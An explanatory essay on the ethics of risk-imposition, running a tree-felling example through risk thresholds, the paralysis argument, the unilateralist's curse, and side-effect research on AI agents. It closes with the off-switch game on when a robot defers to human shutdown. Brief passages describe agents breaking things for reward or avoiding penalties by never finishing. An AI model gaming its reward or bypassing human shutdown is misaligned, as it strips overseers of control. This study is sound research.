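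Huemer finds the same problem in criminal courts. Suppose a court may convict only defendants who have less than a 1 per cent chance of being innocent, and it convicts 100 people who each have a 0.9 per cent chance. If the cases are independent, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 is innocent. Anyone who sets up such a system knows that it will eventually punish an innocent person, which Anscombe says nobody may knowingly do.

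Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the limit should apply separately to each person whose rights are at stake. On this view, Ana may fell both trees because Ben and Carla each face a risk of 6 per cent. But if both trees stand beside Ben's house, he faces the whole 11.6 per cent and the problem returns.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports that Huemer objects that this version of the limit can favour exposing many people to a risk over exposing one person to a slightly larger one. With a limit of 10 per cent, Ana would not be allowed to expose one neighbour to an 11 per cent risk, but she would be allowed to expose a hundred neighbours to a 9 per cent risk each, and on average nine of them would suffer the harm.

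Another way to make a prohibition nearly absolute is to cap the value of the good that might outweigh it. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. An act certain to kill an innocent person is then never justified, but one with a risk of up to 10 per cent can be. Suppose a rescuer has two missions, each with a 6 per cent chance of killing a bystander, which counts as −60. She may go on the first if it saves enough people to be worth more than 60. The second would bring the total to −120, which no number of lives saved could outweigh, so she may not go.

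This avoids the contradiction, because the second mission is permissible only if she has not already gone on the first. But it seems wrong that people in danger should have a weaker claim to rescue because she has already saved others.

### Risks within a fair system

Under any of these rules, someone who recklessly endangers Ben but happens not to hurt him has caused no harm to count. Many people think she has wronged him anyway. In 2003, Sven Ove Hansson proposed a condition that applies to the risk exposure itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable on this condition if and only if the exposure belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

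Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also travel by car or bus, eat food that arrives by lorry, and may one day need an ambulance. If everyone in Ana's street may fell their own trees, provided they hire a qualified tree surgeon and carry insurance, Ben benefits from the same arrangement that puts his roof at risk. If he has no trees and gets nothing else in return, Ana has a much weaker case.

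Hansson's condition explains why we accept some risks that other people impose on us and resent others of the same size. But it doesn't settle how equal the benefits have to be, or whether "advantage" means being better off than with no such risks or than under some fairer system. It also doesn't settle whether to judge advantage by people's prospects beforehand or by what actually happens to them. Reasonable people accept a tiny risk of death for a small convenience, as when they cycle to a shop instead of walking. If a whole city does this, a few people will die so that many can save half an hour. The system worked to everyone's advantage beforehand, but not to the advantage of those who died. Philosophers disagree about which of the two matters, much as they did about Teresa's choice between two medicines.

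### An argument for staying as still as possible

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that if harms count for more than benefits, we should do almost nothing. They think this conclusion is absurd, and that something in the ordinary view of harm must therefore be wrong.

They begin with a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. If you roll them, you get a dollar. A result below the average will save a life, and any other result will kill someone. Anyone who thinks that harms count for more than benefits should refuse to roll. Driving to the supermarket seems similar because, like helping the old woman across the road, it affects who is born, and so leads to some fatal accidents and prevents others. We can set out the argument in six premises:

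1. Almost anything you do will lead to many harms and benefits that you cannot foresee, and together these matter far more than the effects you can foresee.
2. If you go out and act, you do the unforeseen harms that result. If you sit still, you merely allow whatever harms occur.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm.
4. Reasons to provide a benefit are not stronger in the same way than reasons to allow one.
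5. You have no more reason to expect unforeseen harms, or unforeseen benefits, from acting than from sitting still.
6. When you are uncertain about outcomes, you should apply the expected-value rule to these reasons.

It follows that you should sit still, or at least do as little as possible.

The fourth premise rules out an equal extra weight on benefits, which would cancel the extra weight on harms. MacAskill and Mogensen defend it with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five people you cannot reach. If providing a benefit yourself mattered more than allowing one to the same degree that killing matters more than letting die, you should save the one person, but clearly you should hand over the vial.

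The argument works even if causing a death is only slightly worse than allowing one. Suppose you expect 1,000 unforeseen deaths and 1,000 unforeseen rescues whether you drive to the shop or stay at home. If a death you cause counts for 1.1 and a death you allow counts for 1, driving is worse by the equivalent of 100 allowed deaths, which outweighs the benefit of buying milk.

### Ways out of paralysis

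One could reject the first premise by setting aside effects that nobody could foresee, as James Lenman recommends. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that we would then need to say how unlikely an effect must be before we may ignore it. Suppose pressing a button has a chance just below the cut-off of killing one person. If you learn that it has the same small chance of killing a million people, you should clearly reconsider pressing it. This is a good objection to a fixed cut-off, but Lenman might say that he meant effects we have no evidence about, not effects with a known small probability.

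Another objection starts from a common account of harm, on which an action harms you only if you would have been better off without it. On this account, Ana's trip to the shop does not harm people who exist only because of it, unless their lives are worse than never existing. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the trip also affects many people who would have existed anyway, such as someone hit by a driver who was born only because of the trip. They expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before the trip affects only people who owe their existence to it.

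Other objections challenge the second premise. One is that the other driver chose to drive, so perhaps the accident is that driver's doing and not Ana's. But it would be wrong to sell weapons to a brutal dictator, even though the dictator decides how to use them and could buy them elsewhere. Another is that the causal chain may seem too complicated for Ana to count as doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a machine with millions of unknown parts. If you press its button knowing that someone will die as a result, you have killed that person, however complicated the machine is.

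In both replies, the agent knows that the harm will follow. Ana doesn't know this about any particular harm, so the replies show only that complicated causal chains and other people's choices don't always excuse us.

Sitting still also may not count as merely allowing things to happen. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until she suffocates, you have killed her by not moving. Jonathan Bennett proposed that, roughly, you make something happen if it would not have happened under most of the other ways you could have moved. By this test, if Ana sits still all day, she makes the exact future that follows happen too, because most alternatives would not have led to it, and so she has no reason to prefer sitting still.

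MacAskill and Mogensen reply that each event in that future might still have happened under most alternatives, even if the whole combination would not. They also doubt Bennett's test. Suppose Henry lies still, daydreaming, in a room where any movement would stop dust from settling on an electric circuit and setting off a bomb. He seems to be letting the bomb's victim die rather than killing him. They are not fully confident that the argument favours immobility, but suggest that it would otherwise require something almost as bad, such as following every impulse and never planning. This suggestion is less convincing, because someone who drives to the shop on impulse delays as many people as someone who planned the trip.

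A more promising objection is that the asymmetry does not apply here, even if all six premises about harm in general are true. As far as anyone can tell, Ana's trip is better for her than staying at home and no worse for any other particular person. It therefore satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle, and she could justify it to everyone in advance.

MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case from Frances Kamm. A town could buy a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Every resident is as likely as any other to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's prospects. Most people still think the town should not buy it. But the ambulance differs from Ana's trip because it detects a particular person in its path and drives on, while no person or machine makes such a choice about the trip's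 victims. One can therefore object to the ambulance and accept the trip.

MacAskill and Mogensen favour a different solution. The unforeseen effects of a trip to the shop outweigh its intended benefit because that benefit is small. Someone working to prevent a pandemic that could wipe out humanity aims for a benefit to the distant future that may be as large as the unforeseen harms. People who accept the asymmetries could therefore escape paralysis by devoting their lives to the long-term future. This would be extremely demanding, and it would work only if we could tell which actions improve the distant future. People worried about cluelessness doubt that we can. The alternative is to revise the asymmetries.

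Even if the argument succeeded, it would not be a reason for Ana to keep the tree, because if she cancels the tree surgeon and spends the morning in town, she will delay other people instead. It would only be a reason to sit still rather than carry out either plan.

### Artificial agents that consider others

Researchers who build artificial agents have to write "leave others no worse off" as a formula. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, a number its designers assign to results. If the designers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it may break a vase in its way. Dario Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that the real aim is to avoid negative externalities: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

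Early proposals measured side effects by what the agent could still do afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2020) rewards an agent for staying able to complete tasks that someone might give it later. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) has the agent estimate another's reward by working out what it would receive if the two swapped places. This is useful if they want similar things, but otherwise the agent makes Ana's mistake of picturing Ben's kitchen with her own tastes.

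Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, instead give the agent a list of possible value functions for the people who will use the place after it, with a probability for each. A value function V gives the total reward a person can expect from a given state of the world onwards. Apart from a discount for delay, the agent maximises

α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × F

The numbers α₁ and α₂, which they call caring coefficients, set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to the effect on others. We can apply each of their three proposed versions of F to the tree by setting both coefficients to 1 and treating Ben's three possible reactions as three value functions.

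| Version of F | Formula | F if Ana fells the tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) × V(end) | −14 | +16 |
| Worst case | lowest V(end) with any probability | −80 | −50 |
| No worse off | Σ P(V) × min(V(end), V(start)) | −24 | +6 |

The third version uses Ben's starting position or his final position, whichever is lower, so Ana loses credit if he ends up worse off but gains none if he ends up better off. This is an extreme form of the harm–benefit asymmetry, but it still favours felling the tree unless α₂ is above 1.25. Only the worst-case version, which ignores probabilities as Rawls's rule does, favours leaving the tree.

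The researchers tested the expected-value version in a simulated kitchen. They compared it with an agent that ignored others and with one that imagined itself as the next cook, which was based on Krakovna and colleagues' approach. The table gives the extra steps for the agent, then for the next cook.

| Task | Ignores others | Imagines itself next | Considers the next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
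| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, both of the more careful agents closed the fridge so that the food would not spoil, and in the cookie task both helped by turning on the oven early. Two other tasks show what happens when people differ. After cooking with peanuts, the agent that imagined itself as the next cook only cleaned the kitchen, but the actual next cook had an allergy and needed it disinfected. The same agent, which was tall, put the salt on a high shelf, where the next cook took longer to reach it.

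A further test compared the three versions of F. Six agents took turns playing with a doll, each entering by a different door. With the expected-value version, the first agent left the doll near most of the other doors. With the worst-case version, it placed the doll to make the furthest agent's walk as short as possible. With the no-worse-off version, it put the doll back where it had found it, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent. As a result, the others missed a benefit.

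Caring more about one person can also harm another. In a garden test, one agent lost 20 points whenever someone walked across its garden. A second agent took the shortcut across the garden when its caring coefficient for the owner was 0, and walked around when the coefficient was 1. At 10, it gave up 50 points to put up a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer route too.

The 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* includes a test in which two agents needed the same key. Returning the key lowered the first agent's reward by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it once α₂, the weight it gave the second agent's reward, was above 1/90. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent also let the second go first, which shifted 8 points of reward to the second without raising the total. In another test, large weights led the first agent to carry materials for the second even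 though it lost more reward than the second gained.

These results show that the formula can produce considerate behaviour when the agent has the right information. They provide little evidence about acting on guesses, because in most of the tests the agent knew the other's value function for certain. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong distribution could lead to harmful behaviour, and that different agents' rewards may be on different scales. There is also a problem similar to the one in the paralysis argument. The agent accounts for its effect on others only when it finishes, so it may avoid a penalty by never finishing. The researchers prove that this cannot happen with the expected-value version if every step reduces the agent's total reward, the agent does not discount the future, and some way of acting is sure to finish.

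Related work widens what counts as a side effect. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines side effects by how a plan affects what other agents are able to do. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) considers effects on what others know and believe. For instance, if Ben saw a tree surgeon measuring the trunk, he might buy blinds he will never need. The 2023 paper extends an existing method to avoid some of these effects, but only in certain cases.

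### No worse off than what?

The no-worse-off version needs a baseline, a situation to compare the result with. In their preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use the starting state because it is one of the simplest baselines. They also describe two alternatives that Krakovna and colleagues considered in 2019: what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and what would happen if it did nothing now.

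The choice of baseline matters when things would change even if nobody acted. Suppose Ana's tree is diseased and will be gone by spring unless she pays 10 to treat it. She knows that Ben loves the shade and will lose 80 without it. This time her gain of 30 comes from selling the timber, which will be worthless if she waits. The two right-hand columns show her own result plus either Ben's result or the baseline, whichever is lower. The baseline is 0 for the starting state and −80 for inaction.

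| What Ana does | Ana | Ben | Total with the starting state as baseline | Total with inaction as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the tree | −10 | 0 | −10 | −90 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −80 | −80 | −80 |
| Fells it now | +30 | −80 | −50 | −50 |

If she compares Ben's position with the starting state, she should treat the tree, because doing nothing would leave him worse off. If she compares it with the result of inaction, saving his shade counts as a benefit, which carries no weight in her choice, so she should fell the tree and sell the timber.

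These baselines reflect different views of what Ben can expect from Ana. If she compares outcomes with the starting state, she has to protect him from losses she did not cause, but if she compares them with inaction, she only has to avoid making things worse. Inaction is closer to the ordinary idea of doing no harm, but it is harder to use because she has to predict what would happen without her, whereas she can observe the starting state directly.

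Once Ana has begun, doing nothing from now on is a different baseline from never having started. Suppose she has sawn halfway through the trunk. If she walks away, the tree will fall on Ben's roof and he will lose 200. If she finishes the job safely, she will lose 20 and Ben will lose only his shade, worth 80. Compared with never having started, finishing totals −20 − 80 = −100 and walking away totals −200, so she should finish. Compared with doing nothing from now on, Ben is counted at −200 either way, so finishing totals −220 and walking away totals −200, and she should let the tree fall on his house. That conclusion is plainly wrong, for the same reason it is wrong to lie still on top of someone who cannot breathe.

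In the original example, the tree is healthy and Ana has not touched it. Ben is therefore at 0 under all three baselines, so she can use any of them.

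## What changes when several people could each take the same action?

So far, only Ana could cut down the tree. Suppose instead that she and four other households jointly own the lane where it stands, and any of the five may cut it down without asking the others. Each household wants whatever is best for the whole street, including Ben, and makes its own estimate of the total gain or loss. If four households think the tree should stay and the fifth thinks it should go, the fifth will cut it down.

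In a unilateralist situation, any one member of a group can bring about or block something that affects everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) argues that well-meaning people in such a situation will act too often if each follows their own judgement. In one of its examples, a team of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one thinks publication would help people prepare defences, and he mentions it at a conference.

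### The most optimistic person decides

Let V be the true value of the action to everyone, and suppose it is negative, so that nobody should act. Each person's estimate is V + d, where d is a random error. A person who acts whenever the estimate is above zero will act wrongly if d > −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the probability of this mistake is 1 − F(−V).

The tree survives only if all N people decline. When their errors are independent, we multiply F(−V) by itself N times to get the chance that they all decline, so

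P(someone wrongly acts) = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose felling the tree would leave the street worse off by 50 in total, as in the first table when Ben missed his shade. The households' errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 50. In units of 50, V is −1 and F(1) is about 0.841.

| Households able to fell the tree | Chance that somebody wrongly fells it | Expected loss to the street |
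|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 8 |
| 2 | 29% | 15 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 25 |
| 5 | 58% | 29 |
| 20 | 97% | 48 |

None of these households is selfish, and each is as likely to guess too low as too high. The average of twenty guesses would be very accurate, but the highest guess determines what happens, and the highest of twenty is usually further from the truth than the highest of two.

If the action is good, it helps to have more people who can take it. When V is +1, one household has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly leaving the tree, but the chance that all five do so is about 1 in 10,000. Whether a larger group does better overall therefore depends on how often the available actions are good. If V follows a standard normal distribution, so that good and bad actions are equally common, two people who each follow their own estimate do exactly as well on average as one person, and three or more do worse.

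Bostrom and colleagues use the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a real example. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the first half of the nineteenth century, but a landowner named Thomas Austin did so in 1859. He imported a dozen or two, reportedly expecting them to do little harm, and they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The example fits the model imperfectly, because Austin also wanted something to hunt, and we don't know how many other landowners had considered introducing rabbits and decided against it.

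### Auctions and vetoes

Economists call a similar problem the winner's curse. Several people bid for an item that is worth the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much. The person with the highest estimate wins the auction and has probably overestimated. A careful bidder therefore considers what the item would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower than hers, and bids below her first estimate.

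People often fail to make this correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reprints results from experiments that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994. In one design, the best bid was about 3, but participants bid 3.78 on average. In another, where the same failure of reasoning leads people to bid too little, the best bid was about 1 and the average was 0.74. In a third, where the failure makes no difference, the best bid was 2 and the average was 2.03. Eagerness to win would not alone produce this pattern, because it would have raised bids in all three designs.

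The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block a good action. Suppose the tree can come down only if all five households sign a form, and felling it would be worth +50. If each household has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks the felling is 58 per cent. In the Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues use to illustrate this, the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay. The 2016 version of their work, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, adds the example of the veto in the United Nations Security Council, though countries also use their vetoes out of national interest.

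Requiring unanimity can be reasonable. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* accepts the usual finding that it combines people's knowledge poorly, but considers members who also gain or lose personally by how they vote. Under majority rule, such a member can vote for her own advantage and hope the others get the decision right. Unanimity reduces this temptation because every member shares the responsibility equally.

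### Ways to correct for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for unilateralist situations, where any member of a group can take an action, or block it, alone. Under this principle, members who act for the common good should become less likely to do either alone, by just enough that the group would act neither too often nor too rarely if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to follow it.

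The households can start by sharing what they know. This is the best method if it works, since one of them may know something the others have missed. But it takes time, and people who could all take the same action may not know of one another. The scientists with the dangerous virus also cannot consult other experts without giving away the secret. Even people who have heard all the same facts may still disagree.

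A household can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone. Ana's decision makes a difference only if all the others leave the tree standing, so she should estimate the value of felling it on that assumption. She can use Bayes' rule, as she did with Ben's shrub, and treat the others' inaction as evidence. They are more likely to leave the tree standing when V is low, so assuming that they do lowers her estimate.

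Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before anyone acts on it, assuming that V and the errors both follow standard normal distributions. The threshold is 0.54 when two people could act and 1 when four could. In the tree example, these correspond to estimated gains of 27 and 50. A household that estimates the gain at 40 should therefore fell the tree if one other household could do so, but leave it if three others could.

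With two people, the threshold is 0.54. Half of the variation in their estimates is error, so someone whose estimate is 0.54 should halve it to 0.27 even if nobody else is involved. If she then supposes that the other person's estimate was below 0.54, the expected value of acting falls to zero, the same as not acting.

The remaining method is to let somebody else decide while keeping one's own opinion. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the curse, because the decision no longer falls to the most optimistic person. Existing laws and customs can also remove it, and where there are none, people can create a procedure. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they had discussed its dangers. At a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, they largely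 agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Bostrom and colleagues plotted the payoffs of these methods for five people. A majority vote came close to what people would achieve if they knew V, and the threshold and the tallest-decides rule greatly reduced the losses from bad actions. The table gives figures calculated from their assumptions, with averages over all values of V in the last column.

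| Rule for five people | A bad action (V = −1) goes ahead | A good action (V = +1) does not | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
| Each acts only above a threshold of about 1.13 | 8% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 1% | 0.36 |
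| They all know V | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

The threshold achieves most of the improvement without any communication, but each person has to know roughly how many others could act and how unreliable their estimates are. Voting doesn't require this knowledge. If a vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining one and acting only if the majority would probably be in favour. This helps less if people assume that others share their views.

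A vote among the owners of the lane would leave out Ben, who may lose 80 but has no right to cut down the tree. Bostrom and colleagues grant that this objection has weight but do not settle who should vote. They also note that a vote among people who are able to act can be biased, because people who judged the action harmful long ago may never have acquired the means to take it. But they see a case for excluding anyone who plans to go ahead whatever the result. Including Ben would require a way to learn what he thinks, and a later section covers several, including payments that reward truthful answers.

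### How much can careful reasoning achieve?

The formula 1 − F(−V)^N applies to people who ignore what the others' inaction would reveal. Some people say that rational people would take this into account and so escape the curse. We can use an example from the 2013 working paper to see how far this is true. Each person sees either a green light, which recommends acting, or a red one, and a green light is right 75 per cent of the time. We add the assumptions that a red light is equally reliable, that good and bad actions are equally likely and have equal stakes, and that there are three people.

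Ana sees a green light. If the others act whenever they see green, she should suppose that both saw red. Two red lights and one green give only a 25 per cent chance that the action is good, so she should decline. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody acts, and Ana can't infer anything about the others' lights from their inaction. The chance that the action is good is then back to 75 per cent, so she should act.

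Each person can reduce the risk of a mistake by acting on a green light only some of the time. The right probability is about 0.7 for three people and about 0.15 for 15. If 15 people always acted on green, somebody would take a bad action 99 per cent of the time. Using the right probability lowers this to 43 per cent, but the group then also fails to take a good action 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would do far better, with an error rate below 2 per cent.

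*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight main experiments with 1,518 participants, including doctors, judges and elected policymakers. People who could each force an event had the same goal but different information. They often forced the event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from acting when the event looked desirable. The tendency to act on a slight advantage was usually stronger, so people forced the event too often. Their dislike of sole responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

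In one of the games, a prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private clue and knows how likely it is to be right, from 51 to 100 per cent. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation from 2025, approximates how reliable a clue had to be before people insisted on B. For a prize of one cent, the average threshold was 76 per cent in a group of three and 77 per cent in a group of 40, while the best threshold rises from about 75 per cent to about 96 per cent between those group sizes. For a prize of a dollar, people set their thresholds about 4 points higher, which made a group of three slightly too cautious and left a group of 40 much too bold.

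If all 40 used a threshold of 77, they would open the wrong box about 90 per cent of the time when the prize was in A. With the best threshold, that would fall to about 5 per cent, and they would rarely miss the prize when it was in B. Here rational people largely escape the curse, because someone in a group of 40 will probably have an almost conclusive clue and everyone else can leave the decision to that person. Nobody who sees only a coloured light has such a clue. Ana should therefore consider whether anyone in the street, such as Ben's sister, could have excellent evidence about him, or whether they are all guessing from the same few remarks.

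### Shared mistakes and different values

If all five households read the same misleading survey about shade, their errors are not independent. If they all make exactly the same error, they act like one household, and the chance of wrongly felling the tree drops from 58 to 16 per cent. If half of the variance in each household's errors comes from the shared survey, the chance is about 41 per cent. Shared errors also weaken remedies such as averaging the five estimates. Averaging leaves a 1 per cent chance of the mistake when the errors are independent, but about 10 per cent when they are half shared.

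Agreement among many people can be weaker evidence when they all took their opinion from the same source. A comment on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90 per cent take their opinion from a single guru, while the other 10 per cent follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong. The minority may have the better evidence, despite being outnumbered, because its members reached their view separately.

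The model also assumes that everyone judges V by the same standard. Suppose that the households agree on all the facts, including how much Ben would lose, but Ana cares less than the others about the owls. Her total is +10 and theirs are all negative, but she hasn't overestimated anything, and learning that the others declined gives her no reason to think she has. There may be no true V for her to be wrong about. The others could still object that she has unfairly imposed her values on them, and she would have to answer that objection even if she had made no mistake.

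Most disagreements involve both facts and values, so Ana needs to know why her neighbours declined. If one of them leaves the tree alone because he has seen bats nesting in it, she should lower her estimate. If he declines because he cares more about bats than she does, she has learned about his values.

If a household fells the tree out of self-interest, the harm to the street is an ordinary externality, and better estimates would not prevent it. Helping a group act together can even do harm when the group's aims are bad for everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues mention a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by leaving, where society is better off if the bosses do not defer to one another.

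### Dissenters who were right

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what we now regard as progress began with people who defied the opinion of their time. In the 2013 version, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Both versions discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, so he would have lost a vote among them, though he might have won one that included the public.

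They suggest several reasons why the principle could still be sound. We may remember successful dissenters better than failed ones. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. Or the dissenters may have been lucky. Many separate strokes of luck would be hard to believe, but if the results all depended on whether science and invention turned out well, their success was more like a single stroke of luck.

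We should adopt the principle if the dissenters were lucky. But if the curse was offsetting too much deference, and people are still too deferential, adopting the principle would make things worse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already conform by instinct, stay loyal to their group, and lose money or promotion if they dissent, and that a general rule of conformity would add to these pressures. Its examples of people who did good on their own include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. But heroes are not a fair sample of everyone who ignored the majority. Schindler and Tubman also opposed people whose values were monstrous, so we can learn little from their cases about groups that share a goal. Semmelweis is a better example, since he and his colleagues all wanted patients to live. Washing hands also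 took little effort and was easy to stop and test.

Suppose that every proposal in the five-person model is worth either +1 or −1. Letting everyone follow their own estimate then does better than a majority vote only if more than about 95 per cent of the proposals are good. This comparison assumes that voting takes no time or effort and that the voters think for themselves. If a real majority shared the same mistakes or punished anyone who disagreed, the required percentage would be much lower.

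In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, even if rival researchers have rejected it, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Entrepreneurs may be wrong to expect success, but society gains when many of them try. He thinks the curse matters most where these protections are missing or weak, as with small chances of disaster, badly regulated industries and new technologies. In the 1920s, for instance, governments had no effective way to control pollution, so nobody stopped the inventor who put lead in petrol.

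By this reasoning, how cautious Ana should be depends on what happens after she decides. If the council has to approve every felling, and will inspect the tree and consult the neighbours first, she can apply based on a hopeful estimate. If she is wrong, she will probably lose only the fee. But if she can fell the tree this afternoon without approval, nobody will correct her estimate unless she does.

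## When should those affected be asked, and will they answer truthfully?

Ben knows best what the tree is worth to him, so Ana could correct her estimate by asking him, but asking takes time and he may have a reason to mislead her. We return to the original example, in which only Ana can fell the tree. She gains 30 from doing so, while Ben gains 20 (probability 0.5), is unaffected (0.2) or loses 80 (0.3).

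### What an honest answer is worth

If Ana decides without asking, she fells the tree, for an expected total of +16. Suppose instead that Ben tells her truthfully which of the three cases is real. She still fells the tree if he would gain or would not mind, but she leaves it if he would lose 80, which makes the total in that case 0 instead of −50. The expected total is then 0.5×50 + 0.2×30 + 0.3×0 = 31. A truthful answer therefore raises the expected total by 15, and Ana should ask unless asking would itself lower their total by more than that.

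The same reasoning applies to any set of options. If V₁ to Vₙ are their values, then

E[max(V₁, …, Vₙ)] ≥ max(E[V₁], …, E[Vₙ])

On the left, the agent learns the facts and then takes the best option. On the right, she has to pick a single option for all cases. An agent who knows the facts can still pick the option she would have picked without them, so on average she cannot do worse.

The two sides are equal when the same option is best in every case. If Ben stood to lose only 25, felling would total at least +5 whatever he told her, so his answer would be worth nothing as information. He might still want her to ask, out of courtesy.

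An unreliable answer is worth less. Suppose Ana asks Ben's friend, who is right 68 per cent of the time. She would change her plan only if the friend said Ben would lose, and the probability of that is about 0.32. Leaving the tree would then avoid an expected total of about −17, so the friend's opinion is worth about 5, a third as much as an honest answer from Ben.

### Waiting before an action that cannot be undone

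Suppose Ben is abroad for a year and Ana cannot reach him. If waiting for his answer would reduce any gain from felling the tree by a tenth, the expected total from waiting is 0.9×31 = 27.9, well above the 16 expected from felling it now. She should go ahead without him only if the delay would reduce the gain by more than about 48 per cent.

Waiting is valuable here because a felled tree takes decades to replace. If Ana could replace it instantly at no cost, she could fell it today and put it back if Ben turned out to be unhappy. This plan would be worth the full 31, ignoring Ben's loss before the tree was restored. If a fully grown replacement cost 20, the plan would be worth 31 − 0.3×20 = 25, so waiting would be better. If the replacement cost less than about 10, she should fell the tree at once.

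Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. It depends on learning something before you have to choose. If Ben were never coming back and nobody else could tell Ana more, waiting a year would only postpone the same decision. Waiting can also remove options. If a storm is likely to bring the tree down on Ben's roof this winter, cutting it down now may be the cautious choice.

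### A question and a veto

When Ana asks Ben, she learns what he would gain or lose and weighs it against her own gain. If she gives him a veto, he decides, and only his own stake counts. In the original example, both lead to the same choice because the only loss he might suffer is larger than her gain of 30.

A veto can be worse than not asking at all. Suppose instead that he would lose 10 in the bad case. He would then block the felling, even though it would be worth +20 in total. The expected total with a veto is 31, whereas if Ana felled the tree without consulting him, it would be 0.5×50 + 0.2×30 + 0.3×20 = 37.

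There are still reasons to give Ben a veto. Ana may be wrong that his 10 is worth less than her 30, and she has an interest in the outcome. A veto doesn't require anyone to compare the two. If Ben can only say yes or no, and nobody will pay him either way, he also does best by answering truthfully. And for some decisions, such as surgery, most people think the person affected should be able to refuse even if others would gain more than that person would lose.

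These reasons are weaker when many people hold a veto, as with the five households who all had to sign a form.

### The off-switch game

A robot gardener that works only for Ben has a simpler problem than Ana, because it has no gain of its own to weigh against his. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a robot should let a person stop it. The robot tries to maximise the person's utility. It can act at once, which gives the person a utility U that the robot is uncertain about, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows U, either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

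Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Someone who never makes mistakes permits an action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The first term is then the expected value of the better option, so by the inequality above, Δ is never negative. For Ben, E[U] is −14, so a robot deciding alone would leave the tree standing. If it waits for his decision, he lets it fell the tree only when he would gain 20, so Δ is 0.5×20 = 10.

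The robot benefits from waiting because Ben's decision depends on U. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and could do at least as well by taking the better of its other two options.

People do make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent a person who is more likely to err when little is at stake by

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/s))

where s measures how error-prone the person is. With s at 20, Ben would agree to gain 20 about 73 per cent of the time and agree to lose 80 about 2 per cent of the time, so waiting is still worth about 6.9. Once s is above about 69, he would agree to lose 80 almost one time in four. The robot would then do better to leave the tree alone without consulting him.

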